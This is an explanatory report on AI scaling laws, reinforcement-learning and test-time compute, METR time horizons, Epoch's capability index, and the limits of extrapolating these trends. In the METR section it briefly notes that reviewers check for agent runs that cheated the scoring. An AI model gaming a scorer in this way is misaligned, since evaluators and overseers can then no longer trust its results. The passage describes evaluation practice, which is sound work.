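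Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, found that the existence of a scaling law can depend on the choice of measure. They trained agents to play two video games. Elo ratings extrapolated to larger training runs, but average points per game did not, because points don't track learning smoothly. To calculate the ratings, they compared every pair of agents on the same set of levels and counted the higher score on each level as a win. Elo ratings rose by 224 points per tenfold increase in computation in one game and 241 in the other, so the agent trained with ten times the computation wins about four out of five comparisons.

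The overall trend had exceptions. In one of the games, Craftax, the best model size shrank for a stretch as computation increased. Zheng and colleagues argue from this that scaling laws need not exist for every environment. Genewein and colleagues also point to cases in which simple scaling laws break down, although they consider such laws highly predictive over a limited range. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the laws as empirical regularities that have held across six orders of magnitude in model size, and warns that they may fail at untested scales.

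### A wall on a capped test

Shukla (2025), in *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns*, extends the link between loss and capability to a pessimistic forecast. He plots models' accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a newer version of the MMLU exam questions, against training computation. His curve reaches 90%, which he treats as a stand-in for AGI, at about 10²⁵ operations, and levels off near 95%. At 10²⁵ operations, accuracy is rising at a rate of about 12 percentage points per tenfold increase in computation. The rate falls to about 3 points at ten times that computation, and to less than 1 beyond a hundred times.

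But as with MMLU, the cap on scores is enough to produce a curve like this. Suppose that a model's odds of answering correctly rise tenfold with every tenfold increase in computation. Starting from 50%, its scores will be 50%, 91%, 99% and 99.9%. The gains are 41 points, then 8, then less than 1, although the odds improve by the same factor at each step. Shukla finds that the gain shrinks by a factor of about 3.6 with each tenfold increase in computation. Near the top of a scale, odds that rose 3.6-fold each time would produce the same pattern.

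Shukla also bases the S-shaped curve on only two models, which is too few to estimate a ceiling. He takes the exponent 0.34 from Hoffmann and colleagues and describes it as the exponent for computation, but in their formula it is the exponent for model size. When model size and data grow together, the exponent for computation is about 0.15. Halving the reducible loss takes about 90 times the computation under the original formula, but only about 8 times with an exponent of 0.34. A curve built on the larger exponent will therefore flatten too early.

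Shukla expects progress to continue past the scaling wall. He concludes that scale alone won't lead to AGI and that further progress will have to come from better architectures, more efficient models and new training methods. That may well be true, but a test with a maximum score can't establish it.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning gives developers another way to use computation. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Unlike predicting text, this needs no human example of the solution.

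Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, ran the first large systematic study of how well it scales, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is an hour's work by one AI chip). They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems and measured its pass rate, the share of attempts that succeed, on 1,000 problems that they had kept out of training. The results fitted an S-shaped curve:

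pass rate = start + (ceiling − start) / (1 + (midpoint / computation)^steepness)

Here "start" is the pass rate before reinforcement learning, and "ceiling" is the rate the model would approach with unlimited training. The midpoint is the amount of computation that produces half of the total gain. With a steepness of 2, close to one of the fitted values, training produces 90% of the gain at three times the midpoint and 99% at ten times. Another tenfold increase would then add less than 1% of the total gain.

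Khatri and colleagues fitted the formula to the first half of a run of 100,000 GPU-hours, and the second half closely followed the curve. In this formula the rate of solving problems levels off, which challenges the second premise more seriously than the floor under the loss does.

However, the ceiling depends on the method. The best recipe in the study, ScaleRL, had a ceiling of 61%, give or take 2 points. In one comparison, using higher-precision arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Letting the model write longer answers also raised it. A larger model had a much higher ceiling and overtook the smaller one with a sixth as much reinforcement learning. The formula also assumes a fixed model and a fixed set of training problems, and a developer who reaches the ceiling can change both.

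A ceiling is also hard to detect in advance. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the S-curve with a line that is straight on a logarithmic scale and has no ceiling. Over the first 200 steps of training, the two fitted almost equally well. They then continued two training runs of the same base model to nearly twice the computation. The run that used only mathematics problems stayed closer to the straight line, while the one that mixed in programming problems began to flatten, and the straight line increasingly overestimated its scores.

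Shen and colleagues ran into the same difficulty in chess. Most of their runs ended before the curve flattened, so they couldn't identify a ceiling and fitted straight lines instead. The lines were steeper for models whose earlier training included more human games, so these models improved more with each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning. The best share of the total budget to use for reinforcement learning also grew with the size of that budget, rising from 5% to 32% for the smallest model in this comparison.

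Researchers also disagree about whether reinforcement learning creates abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. If it only made them more reliable, the original model's abilities would limit what training could achieve. On easy puzzles, Shen and colleagues found that it mostly strengthened moves the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes promoted correct moves that had been nearly absent, but it also reinforced wrong ones. Cheng and colleagues compared solutions to 240 questions before and after training. They found that 12.7% of the answers after training used a strategy the original model hadn't used in any of 16 attempts at the same question, though it might have with more attempts. In the mathematical model they use to explain their results, training can widen the range of problems a system solves without adding any new strategy.

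Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, argued in October 2025 that reinforcement learning was about to become too expensive to scale much further. He cited a chart that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model, in which using 100 times as much computation for reinforcement learning raised o1's score on a mathematics competition from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times the computation. A later OpenAI chart that included o3 showed roughly the same slope.

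Ord argued that developers could afford the earlier increases in reinforcement learning because they started from almost nothing. If reinforcement learning costs 1% as much as the original training, making it ten times larger raises the total bill by about 9%. Once the two cost the same, making it ten times larger multiplies the total bill by 5.5. Ord estimated that matching the gain from one generation of GPT models to the next would take a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning, which no developer could pay for.

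He was right about the small starting base. Genewein and colleagues report that the later stages of training, including reinforcement learning, have since begun to use as much computation as the original training, or more. His estimate of a millionfold increase is much less certain. It combines two rough exchange rates, one between reinforcement learning and longer thinking and the other between longer thinking and original training, and assumes that neither will change. The 2026 chess results suggest that the first rate does change, because reinforcement learning works better on a better-prepared model. Khatri and colleagues' results suggest that it also changes with the recipe.

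### Test-time compute

Test-time compute is computation spent while a trained model works on a task, usually on a longer chain of reasoning before it answers. In the announcement of o1, a hundredfold increase in test-time compute raised the score on the mathematics competition from about 20% to 80%. Ord found that the same increase had a similar effect for several other models and tests, though some scores levelled off below 80%. On a logarithmic scale, scores rise twice as steeply with test-time compute as with reinforcement learning compute. He concluded that reinforcement learning had helped mostly by teaching models to use longer reasoning.

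Another way to use test-time compute is to have the model attempt a problem repeatedly. If it solves the problem with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* = 2%, ten attempts give an 18% chance and a hundred give 87%. The model itself is no more capable, but a user who can tell which answer is right gets something close to a reliable solver. Without a way to check the answers, the user can't pick out the correct one.

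If *p*, the chance of solving a problem in one attempt, is zero, more attempts don't help. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, the original model succeeded in 3.8% of single attempts at a planning task, BoxNet, and solved 34% of the problems within 1,024 attempts. It would have solved practically all of them if every problem had been equally hard for it. The model must therefore have had almost no chance on most of the problems it failed to solve, and a few thousand more attempts would not have helped much. After reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, the share solved within 1,024 attempts rose to 51%. So test-time compute can reach a plateau on a given model, and further training can then raise that plateau.

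A developer pays for training once and can spread the cost over every user, but test-time compute, such as longer reasoning, costs money each time someone uses the model. Ord estimates that most of the improvement in early reasoning models came from chains of thought about 30 times as long. The cost of running models has already affected how developers train them. The Chinchilla rule of thumb is 20 tokens of text for each parameter, but according to *Agentic Large Language Models*, that ratio is best only for minimising loss on a fixed training budget. Many developers train a smaller model on far more text because it will be cheaper to run.

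### Do falling costs make up for it?

On all these curves, each equal gain requires, at best, multiplying computation by the same factor. Ord therefore expects less progress from scaling than many people do. In his view, growth in initial training had already stalled, and the period when reinforcement learning needed little computation was nearly over. That left longer reasoning, which gives a model more time to solve a problem without making it more intelligent. He thought developers might have lost the ability to turn more computation into more intelligence.

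The main reply is that computation keeps getting cheaper and methods keep improving. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year hardware gives about 1.5 times as much computation per dollar, and better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of three or more. The studies they cite find that the price customers pay for a fixed test score has fallen between 5- and 13-fold a year since 2023, partly because of competition. If prices fell tenfold a year, using a hundred times as much reasoning on a task would cost in two years what the shorter version costs now. At the more cautious fourfold rate that Genewein and colleagues use for the cost of computation, this would take a little over three years.

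The same reasoning applies to training. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a developer needs about 20 months to get the 49-fold increase that halves the reducible loss. If only physical computation grows, at fourfold a year, the same halving takes almost three years. These figures are rough, because Hoffmann and colleagues' formula describes one method of training and a better method would change its constants. But they show why Ord can be right that each further gain takes exponentially more compute while progress still looks steady from year to year, since effective compute is also growing exponentially.

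Steady progress therefore depends on continued growth in inputs and efficiency, which a scaling law can't guarantee. If effective compute only doubled each year, halving the reducible loss would take about five and a half years instead of 20 months. Each halving also removes only half as much loss as the one before. It is an open question whether it also brings only half as much capability.

New methods could raise the limit on performance as well as offset costs. Chinchilla got a better result from the same computation, and in Khatri and colleagues' experiments a change in numerical precision raised a ceiling that extra training alone could not have exceeded. Nobody can predict such improvements from a scaling law, which describes what happens when the method stays the same. Optimists and pessimists therefore both have to make an assumption about whether researchers will keep finding improvements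 large enough to matter. The record since 2020 favours the optimists, but it is short, and the number of researchers and their funding have grown enormously over the same period.

Some evidence from after Ord's essay suggests that computation still produces large gains. Genewein and colleagues list recent AI results that include hundreds of mathematical manuscripts from a single batch of runs and the translation of a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks. These results count against the idea that capability has already stopped growing. They are weaker evidence against the rest of Ord's argument, because many of them required heavy spending on running the models, and he expected further gains to come from such spending.

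A real gain can also cost more than it is worth. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that GPT-4.5's technical improvements were consistent with scaling laws, yet OpenAI discontinued the model. The bottlenecks that Narayanan and Kapoor describe would also delay the returns on a better model. A developer could therefore stop scaling for commercial reasons long before the loss came close to *E*.

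## Capability trends over time and what they measure

Forecasters who expect machines to pass human level often plot capability against time, rather than computation, and extend the line. Most of them use one of two trends. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks AI can complete. Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, considers METR's measure the best available benchmark for extrapolating to very capable AI.

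### How METR measures a time horizon

METR tests AI agents, which are language models that can use tools and take many steps on their own. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR notes that agents often have more trouble stringing many steps together than doing any single step, so it rates tasks by how long they take a person.

To time the tasks, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do them as quickly as they can. These people have about five years of experience on average. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed, and where METR has no reliable times it mostly relies on expert estimates. An agent then attempts each task six times, a program scores the attempts, and reviewers look for runs that cheated the scoring. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes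 the last step, in which METR fits a curve to each agent's results. The curve has this form:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵏ)

Here *p* is the chance that the agent completes a task that takes a person time *t*. This chance is one half when *t* equals *h*, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The exponent *k* determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon, the task length at which *p* is 0.8, is *h* divided by 4^(1/*k*).

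*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) notes that OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes on METR's first set of tasks. Those values imply a *k* of about 0.81, which gives GPT-5 an 89% chance of completing a ten-minute task and a 26% chance of completing an eight-hour one.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, rather than being 50% on every two-hour task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

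| Model | Date | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a working week |

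The first four values come from a revised task set that METR (2026) introduced in January, which has 31 tasks of eight hours or more instead of 14. The revision raised GPT-5's horizon by more than half, although the model hadn't changed. In March, METR also corrected an error in its fitting method, and the correction lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%.

METR warns that time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable on this set of tasks. An agent's horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and estimating it requires tasks the agent mostly fails as well as tasks it mostly completes. The best agents now complete most of the longest tasks, so their horizons lie near or beyond the end of the data. If an agent's success rate falls with task length as steeply as GPT-5's, completing 55% of 16-hour tasks implies a horizon of about 20 hours, while completing 65% implies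 34 hours. In a group of 31 tasks, the difference between 55% and 65% is about three tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already called the revised set nearly saturated.

METR responded in November with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of public models on these tasks. The table's value for GPT-6 Astra comes from this update, as reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

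### How fast the horizon doubles

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| METR, March 2025, for 2019 to 2024 | about 7 months | 3.3 times |
| METR, January 2026, since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| METR, January 2026, since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |
| METR, November 2026, as Faisal reports it | 3.6 months | 10 times |

The pace seems to have picked up around 2024. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. The size of the speed-up depends heavily on the starting date and the tasks. *METR Time Horizons* estimates tenfold growth a year since 2024 rather than seventeenfold, and suggests that METR's choice of tasks may explain some of the speed-up. It also predicts that the pace will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning makes up a sizeable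 share of compute spending. METR's November figure shows no return to the old seven-month pace.

The growth rate is better established than the horizons themselves. METR treats each task's human time as exact, even where only a few people attempted the task or nobody succeeded. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis with this uncertainty included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between one person and another, would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3, and counting the people who failed would raise the horizons by 28 to 47%. The doubling time could also be biased if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, because the long tasks would then look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more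 data.

### How Epoch puts many tests on one scale

A single benchmark is useful only for a few years. Early models score close to zero on it, and later ones score close to the maximum. Epoch AI gets around this with a statistical method that examiners use to compare students who sat different exams. In its simplest form, the method assumes that

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*(*C* − *D*)))

where *C* is the capability of the model, *D* is the difficulty of the benchmark, and *s* is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A program searches for the values that best fit all the known scores at once. The tests overlap, which is what makes the comparison possible. If an old model and a middling one both took an easy test, and the middling one and a new one both took a hard test, the middling model connects the other two. The size of a point and the position of zero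 are arbitrary, as they are for temperature in degrees Celsius.

On Epoch AI's index, GPT-4 scores about 126, o1 142, GPT-5 150 and GPT-6 Astra 167. The best score rose by roughly 9 points a year between GPT-4 and o1. Epoch estimates that it has risen fairly steadily since September 2024, by about 14 points a year. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

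Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* describes a rule of thumb that, among the models METR has tested, the 80% horizon doubles with each rise of about five ECI points. At 14 points a year, the horizon should therefore double every 4.3 months, and at 16.4 points, every 3.7 months. Both figures are close to what METR measures directly. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the ECI and horizon trends draw on many of the same models and both rely on tests with easily checked answers.

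Forecasters also use the rule to estimate horizons that METR can't yet measure well. Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's version of the index to estimate that the best available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Such estimates assume that the rule holds beyond the range in which anyone has tested it.

### One kind of progress, three curves

Suppose the rule of thumb is exact and the index rises 15 points a year. The 80% horizon then doubles three times a year, so it grows eightfold each year. The last column shows how the same models would do on a fixed test of only eight-hour tasks, if success fell as steeply with task length as it did for GPT-5.

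| Year | Capability index | 80% horizon | Score on the fixed test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 15 minutes | 19% |
| 1 | 165 | 2 hours | 56% |
| 2 | 180 | 16 hours | 88% |
| 3 | 195 | 128 hours | 97% |
| 4 | 210 | 1,024 hours | 99.5% |

For the same models, the index would rise steadily, the horizon would grow explosively, and test scores would plateau from the third year on. The shape of a curve therefore can't show on its own that AI is accelerating or has stalled.

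When models score near the maximum on a test, it can no longer show much further improvement. This has happened with the first version of ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle tests that people find easy and machines have found hard. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, reports scores on that version of 98% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in early 2026 and 97.5% for Claude Opus 5 in July. OpenAI reports 98.5% for GPT-6 Astra in September. Over the same period, scores rose sharply on the third version, in which a model has to work out the rules of unfamiliar game-like environments. The foundation's best score was 0.5% around that version's release in March. On the foundation's standard software, Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July and GPT-6 Astra reached 63% in September. Also in September, Astra scored 99.9% with software that used features OpenAI had designed for managing the model's memory,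 so scores on the third version may soon level off too.

FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI, became saturated even faster. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that the best score was about 5% when the test launched in July 2025. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected version and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch declared the tier saturated, so future models can't improve on it, however good they become at mathematics. Mistakes in a test can cause a plateau even earlier. If a tenth of the official answers are wrong, a flawless mathematician scores 90%. Epoch found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems when it prepared the corrected version.

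METR's scale and the ECI avoid this as long as someone keeps adding harder tests. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* points out that nobody can forecast scores on the benchmarks that would challenge the models of 2027, let alone those of 2035, because nobody has built those benchmarks yet. Time horizons at least provide a scale on which future tests can be placed.

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that none of these axes is right. Saying that AI is improving exponentially or leveling off requires a scale on which every unit represents the same amount of improvement, and no scale of AI capability has that property. The available measures can rank models fairly well, but they don't measure how much better one is than another. If Lewis is right, the straight line of the ECI isn't evidence of steady progress, and a bend in it wouldn't be evidence of a slowdown.

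Even on a single scale, people can read the same points differently. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's internal index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws the chart and finds that a one-off jump with the larger Mythos models, followed by a slope only 1.63 times the old one, fits the points quite well. These two readings lead to very different forecasts when extended for several years.

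### Minutes rather than hours

METR's tasks are more self-contained and better specified than most work, and a program can tell whether the agent succeeded. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result. Its November update therefore included tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. There are signs of progress, as METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. But Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

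The best evidence from real work comes from inside the AI companies. For *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether coding agents had succeeded at tasks its researchers gave them. OpenAI left out tasks with unclear outcomes and grouped the rest by the estimated time a person would need. More than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group needed at least one human intervention.

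According to OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (November 2026), the success rate of agents working on their own rose between March and October from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

Naam uses this data to estimate the length of task that agents can complete 80% of the time. He estimates about 16 minutes for OpenAI and about nine minutes for Google, which released a similar chart for a single period with its Gemini 4 Argon model. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upward to account for ambiguous or impossible requests and faults in the agents' tools. The horizons predicted from ECI scores are 33 times as long for OpenAI (roughly nine hours) and 41 times as long for Google (roughly six hours). *AI 2027*'s original scenario was off by a factor of more than 100. Naam also thinks the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon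 grew much more slowly from June to October than it would have on METR's trend.

Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to the task, like a freelancer on the first day, while an OpenAI researcher already knows the code. Naam acknowledges that an expert in the field could be up to ten times as fast as METR's testers. If the full factor of ten applies, the unexplained gap is three- or fourfold, which is six or seven months of progress at METR's latest rate. If none of it applies, the gap is about a year and a half of progress. In either case, the gap would only delay the forecasts, provided that horizons on real tasks grow as fast as horizons on METR's tasks.

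How fast that growth looks in OpenAI's figures depends on the success rate one chooses. Suppose the typical task lasts 2.8 hours in the shorter group and 5.7 hours in the longer one. A curve of METR's kind through both points then gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 13 minutes in October, a doubling every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. Success rose relatively more on the longer tasks, which made the curve flatter, and a flatter curve reaches 80% only at very short tasks. But with only two points, small changes in the data can move the curve a lot. If agents had completed 30% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the same calculation would give an 80% horizon of 36 minutes, more than twice as long despite the worse performance.

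OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed what they ask of agents as the agents improved. If they now assign vaguer or trickier work that would take a person the same number of hours, the success rate will understate the improvement. The success rate would overstate the improvement if researchers had learnt which requests to avoid.

Task length may not be the best predictor of success in real research. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that required code for running finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds rates of 69% for communication and 43% for building research infrastructure. An average success rate across such different kinds of work depends heavily on the mix of tasks.

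Naam's data is a strong reason not to interpret METR's horizons as hours of ordinary work, which METR also advises against, but it is weaker evidence about where the trend is going. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, argue that a limitation measured on one model is evidence about that model on that date, since later models have overcome such limitations within months. They grant that the trend could still stop. For now, the success rates inside OpenAI have at least doubled in seven months, which is hard to reconcile with a plateau under any interpretation.

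### When people stop being a useful yardstick

A scale based on human working time gets harder to use as it approaches the level of the best human work. Timing people on month-long tasks is very expensive. For three attempts at each of a hundred tasks, METR would have to pay for 25 years of expert labour. It can estimate the times instead, but then the chart's vertical axis depends on guesses in the range that interests forecasters most.

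A more basic problem is that the scale cannot distinguish between levels of ability above human level. An AI that completed tasks of every length as reliably as a good expert with enough time would have an infinite 50% horizon, provided its success rate never fell below 50%. A far more capable AI would have the same infinite horizon. As AI approached the expert's level, the line on METR's chart would turn vertical. This would look like an intelligence explosion, but it would only mean that task length no longer limited the AI.

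METR's time-horizon scale can't simply be extended to the work of whole organisations, because it counts only tasks that people can't easily split into independent pieces. A thousand one-hour problems still count as one-hour problems. Genewein and colleagues' example of a group that a superintelligence would have to beat has tens of thousands of experts working for ten years. If there are 20,000 of them and each works 2,000 hours a year, their project takes 400 million hours. A horizon that started at 40 hours and doubled every 3.6 months would reach that number in about seven years, but no rule converts the total hours of people working side by side into the length of one indivisible task. Some tasks, such as proving a theorem that nobody can prove, have no known human completion time.

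Chess engines can play each other, so their ratings kept rising after no human could compete. Most work has no such contest. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed another measure that doesn't require timing humans: the logarithm of a model's perplexity on text, which is the same as the loss in scaling laws. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomes the proposal but notes that it captures only the first stage of training and that scores aren't directly comparable between models that divide text into tokens differently.

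The figures that OpenAI published with the proposal contain a plateau. On this measure, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differed little, but GPT-6.2 was much better than GPT-5.2. During the plateau, METR's 50% horizon for OpenAI's models rose from 3.5 minutes to more than three hours, mostly because of later stages of training and longer reasoning. Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it, and OpenAI admits that it used only a small amount of test text. Even a perfect measurement would eventually flatten as it approached the irreducible loss.

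## How far a trend can be extrapolated

METR's time horizons and Epoch AI's index have both risen for years. A forecaster who extends these trends past AGI assumes that whatever drove the rise will continue to do so. The rise alone doesn't justify that assumption, because every growth trend that eventually ended had also risen beforehand.

### Why a plateau may not show in advance

Growth that runs into a limit often follows an S-curve, or sigmoid. The simplest kind is the logistic curve:

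*y* = *K* / (1 + e^(−*r*(*t* − *m*)))

*K* is the ceiling, *r* is the early growth rate, and *m* is the date at which *y* reaches half of *K*. Long before *m*, the exponential term is so large that the 1 in front of it hardly matters. The formula is then practically the same as *K* × e^(*r*(*t* − *m*)), which is exponential growth with no ceiling at all. The two separate slowly:

| Share of the ceiling reached | Matching exponential, compared with the logistic curve | Growth rate, compared with the start |
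|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% higher | 99% |
| 10% | 11% higher | 90% |
| 25% | 33% higher | 75% |
| 50% | 2 times as high | 50% |
| 90% | 10 times as high | 10% |

A gap of 11% would be impossible to detect in data on AI, and even a twofold gap can fall within the margin of error. METR estimated the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729 minutes, or about half the estimate to 2.3 times the estimate.

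If time horizons followed a logistic curve and initially doubled every four months, they would take about 13 months to climb from 10% to 50% of their ceiling. They would grow fivefold in that time, while an exponential would grow ninefold. A forecaster could easily blame the shortfall on one or two disappointing models, even though time horizons could by then at most double again.

This comparison overstates the problem somewhat. METR's intervals describe how much an estimate might change with an entirely new set of tasks, but all the models attempt mostly the same tasks. If those tasks happen to be easy for machines, every model's horizon estimate is too high, but the slope of the trend hardly changes. A slowdown across several models would therefore show up sooner than the interval for a single model suggests.

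The uncertainty is greatest for the newest models, however, where a plateau would begin. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, so nobody could tell whether the apparent speed-up in the preceding months was real. In March, METR (2026) reported that leaving out the publicly available tasks would cut that model's horizon by 40%. Other reasonable ways of fitting the curve would lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%. METR had also timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in its January set and used estimates for the rest.

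The scale is also uneven. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated how hard METR's 228 tasks are for AI systems. Difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30, but it rises steadily outside that range. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models crossed the easy stretch between 2023 and early 2025, so part of their growth was easier to achieve. Growth then sped up, whereas it should have slowed if the easy stretch had been the main reason for the trend. This is modest evidence against an early plateau. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth, but they stress that it is purely an observation. The horizons are calculated without using release dates, so nothing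 in the method forces the next model to fit the trend.

### Clock speeds, airliners and transistors

Older technologies show how differently a steady trend can turn out.

| Quantity | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Clock speed of Intel's fastest desktop processors | 66 MHz in 1993 to 3.8 GHz in 2004 (58 times) | 6.2 GHz in 2024 (1.6 times) |
| Cruising speed of common airliners | about 300 km/h in 1936 to about 900 km/h in 1958 (3 times) | about 900 km/h today (no change) |
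| Transistors in a leading processor | 3.1 million in 1993 to 125 million in 2004 (40 times) | 114 billion in 2022 (about 900 times) |

Clock speed, the number of cycles a processor completes each second, doubled about every two years from 1993 to 2004. Ten more doublings would have brought it to roughly 3,900 GHz by 2024. Intel had expected its Pentium 4 design to reach 10 GHz, but it cancelled a 4 GHz version in 2004 because of heat. Until then, engineers had lowered the voltage each time they shrank the transistors, so faster chips didn't have to run hotter. By the mid-2000s, the transistors leaked so much current that the voltage could hardly go any lower.

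Transistor counts kept doubling about every two years, although chipmakers needed a growing research effort to manage it. The 2022 processor joins two pieces of silicon, but each piece on its own is close to the trend. Clock speeds stopped rising even though the same companies were making the same chips in the same factories. In 2004, an engineer who understood current leakage would have had reason to treat the two trends differently, but someone who had only the curves would not.

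Airliner speeds stopped rising for another reason. They tripled in the 22 years between the Douglas DC-3 and the Boeing 707, and at that rate today's passengers would travel at around 24,000 km/h, close to orbital speed. That is physically impossible in the atmosphere, but airliners can fly much faster than today's 900 km/h or so. Concorde carried passengers at over 2,000 km/h from 1976 to 2003, but it burned too much fuel and made too much noise, and no airline replaced it with another supersonic aircraft. A trend can therefore stop far below any physical limit because the drawbacks of the next step outweigh its benefits, and the same could happen with AI.

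### New curves on top of old ones

When clock speeds stalled, chipmakers used their extra transistors to build processors that do many calculations at once. Total computation per chip kept growing, and today's AI depends on that growth. Similarly, in many long trends, each method follows its own S-curve, and a new method takes over as the old one flattens, so the overall line stays fairly straight.

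AI since GPT-4 fits the pattern. Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning kept METR's time horizons growing while OpenAI's perplexity figures plateaued. If that plateau was real, its end with GPT-6.2 suggests that even a method that seems exhausted can start to improve again.

The straight line depends on when new methods arrive. Suppose each new method brings a tenfold gain over one year, then stops helping. If a new one arrives every year, capability grows tenfold a year, and nobody can distinguish the separate gains in the total. If the fourth method arrives three years late, capability plateaus for three years, and nobody could have predicted that delay from the first three gains.

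In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) turned this into a mathematical model. They treat a model's time horizon as the product of two S-curves, one for the base model and one for reasoning. They prove that such a product grows exponentially before the first component reaches its midpoint, that its growth rate drops by a step as each component flattens, and that it levels off after the last midpoint. In their fit to METR's data, the base model passed its midpoint in November 2024 and reasoning would pass its own in June 2026. Their forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and flattens after that.

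Ge and colleagues also fitted a single logistic curve, whose midpoint fell on 6 June 2025. The ceiling of such a curve is twice its height at the midpoint. On METR's revised tasks, the best horizons around that date were between two hours (o3, in April) and three and a half hours (GPT-5, in August), so the implied ceiling was between four and seven hours. Claude Opus 4.6 measured about 12 hours in the month the paper appeared. That result alone didn't refute the curve, because its interval began at 5 hours, but the later results of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview and about a working week for GPT-6 Astra refuted it. METR's November estimate of a doubling every 3.6 months also shows no sign of the later bend in the two-part model.

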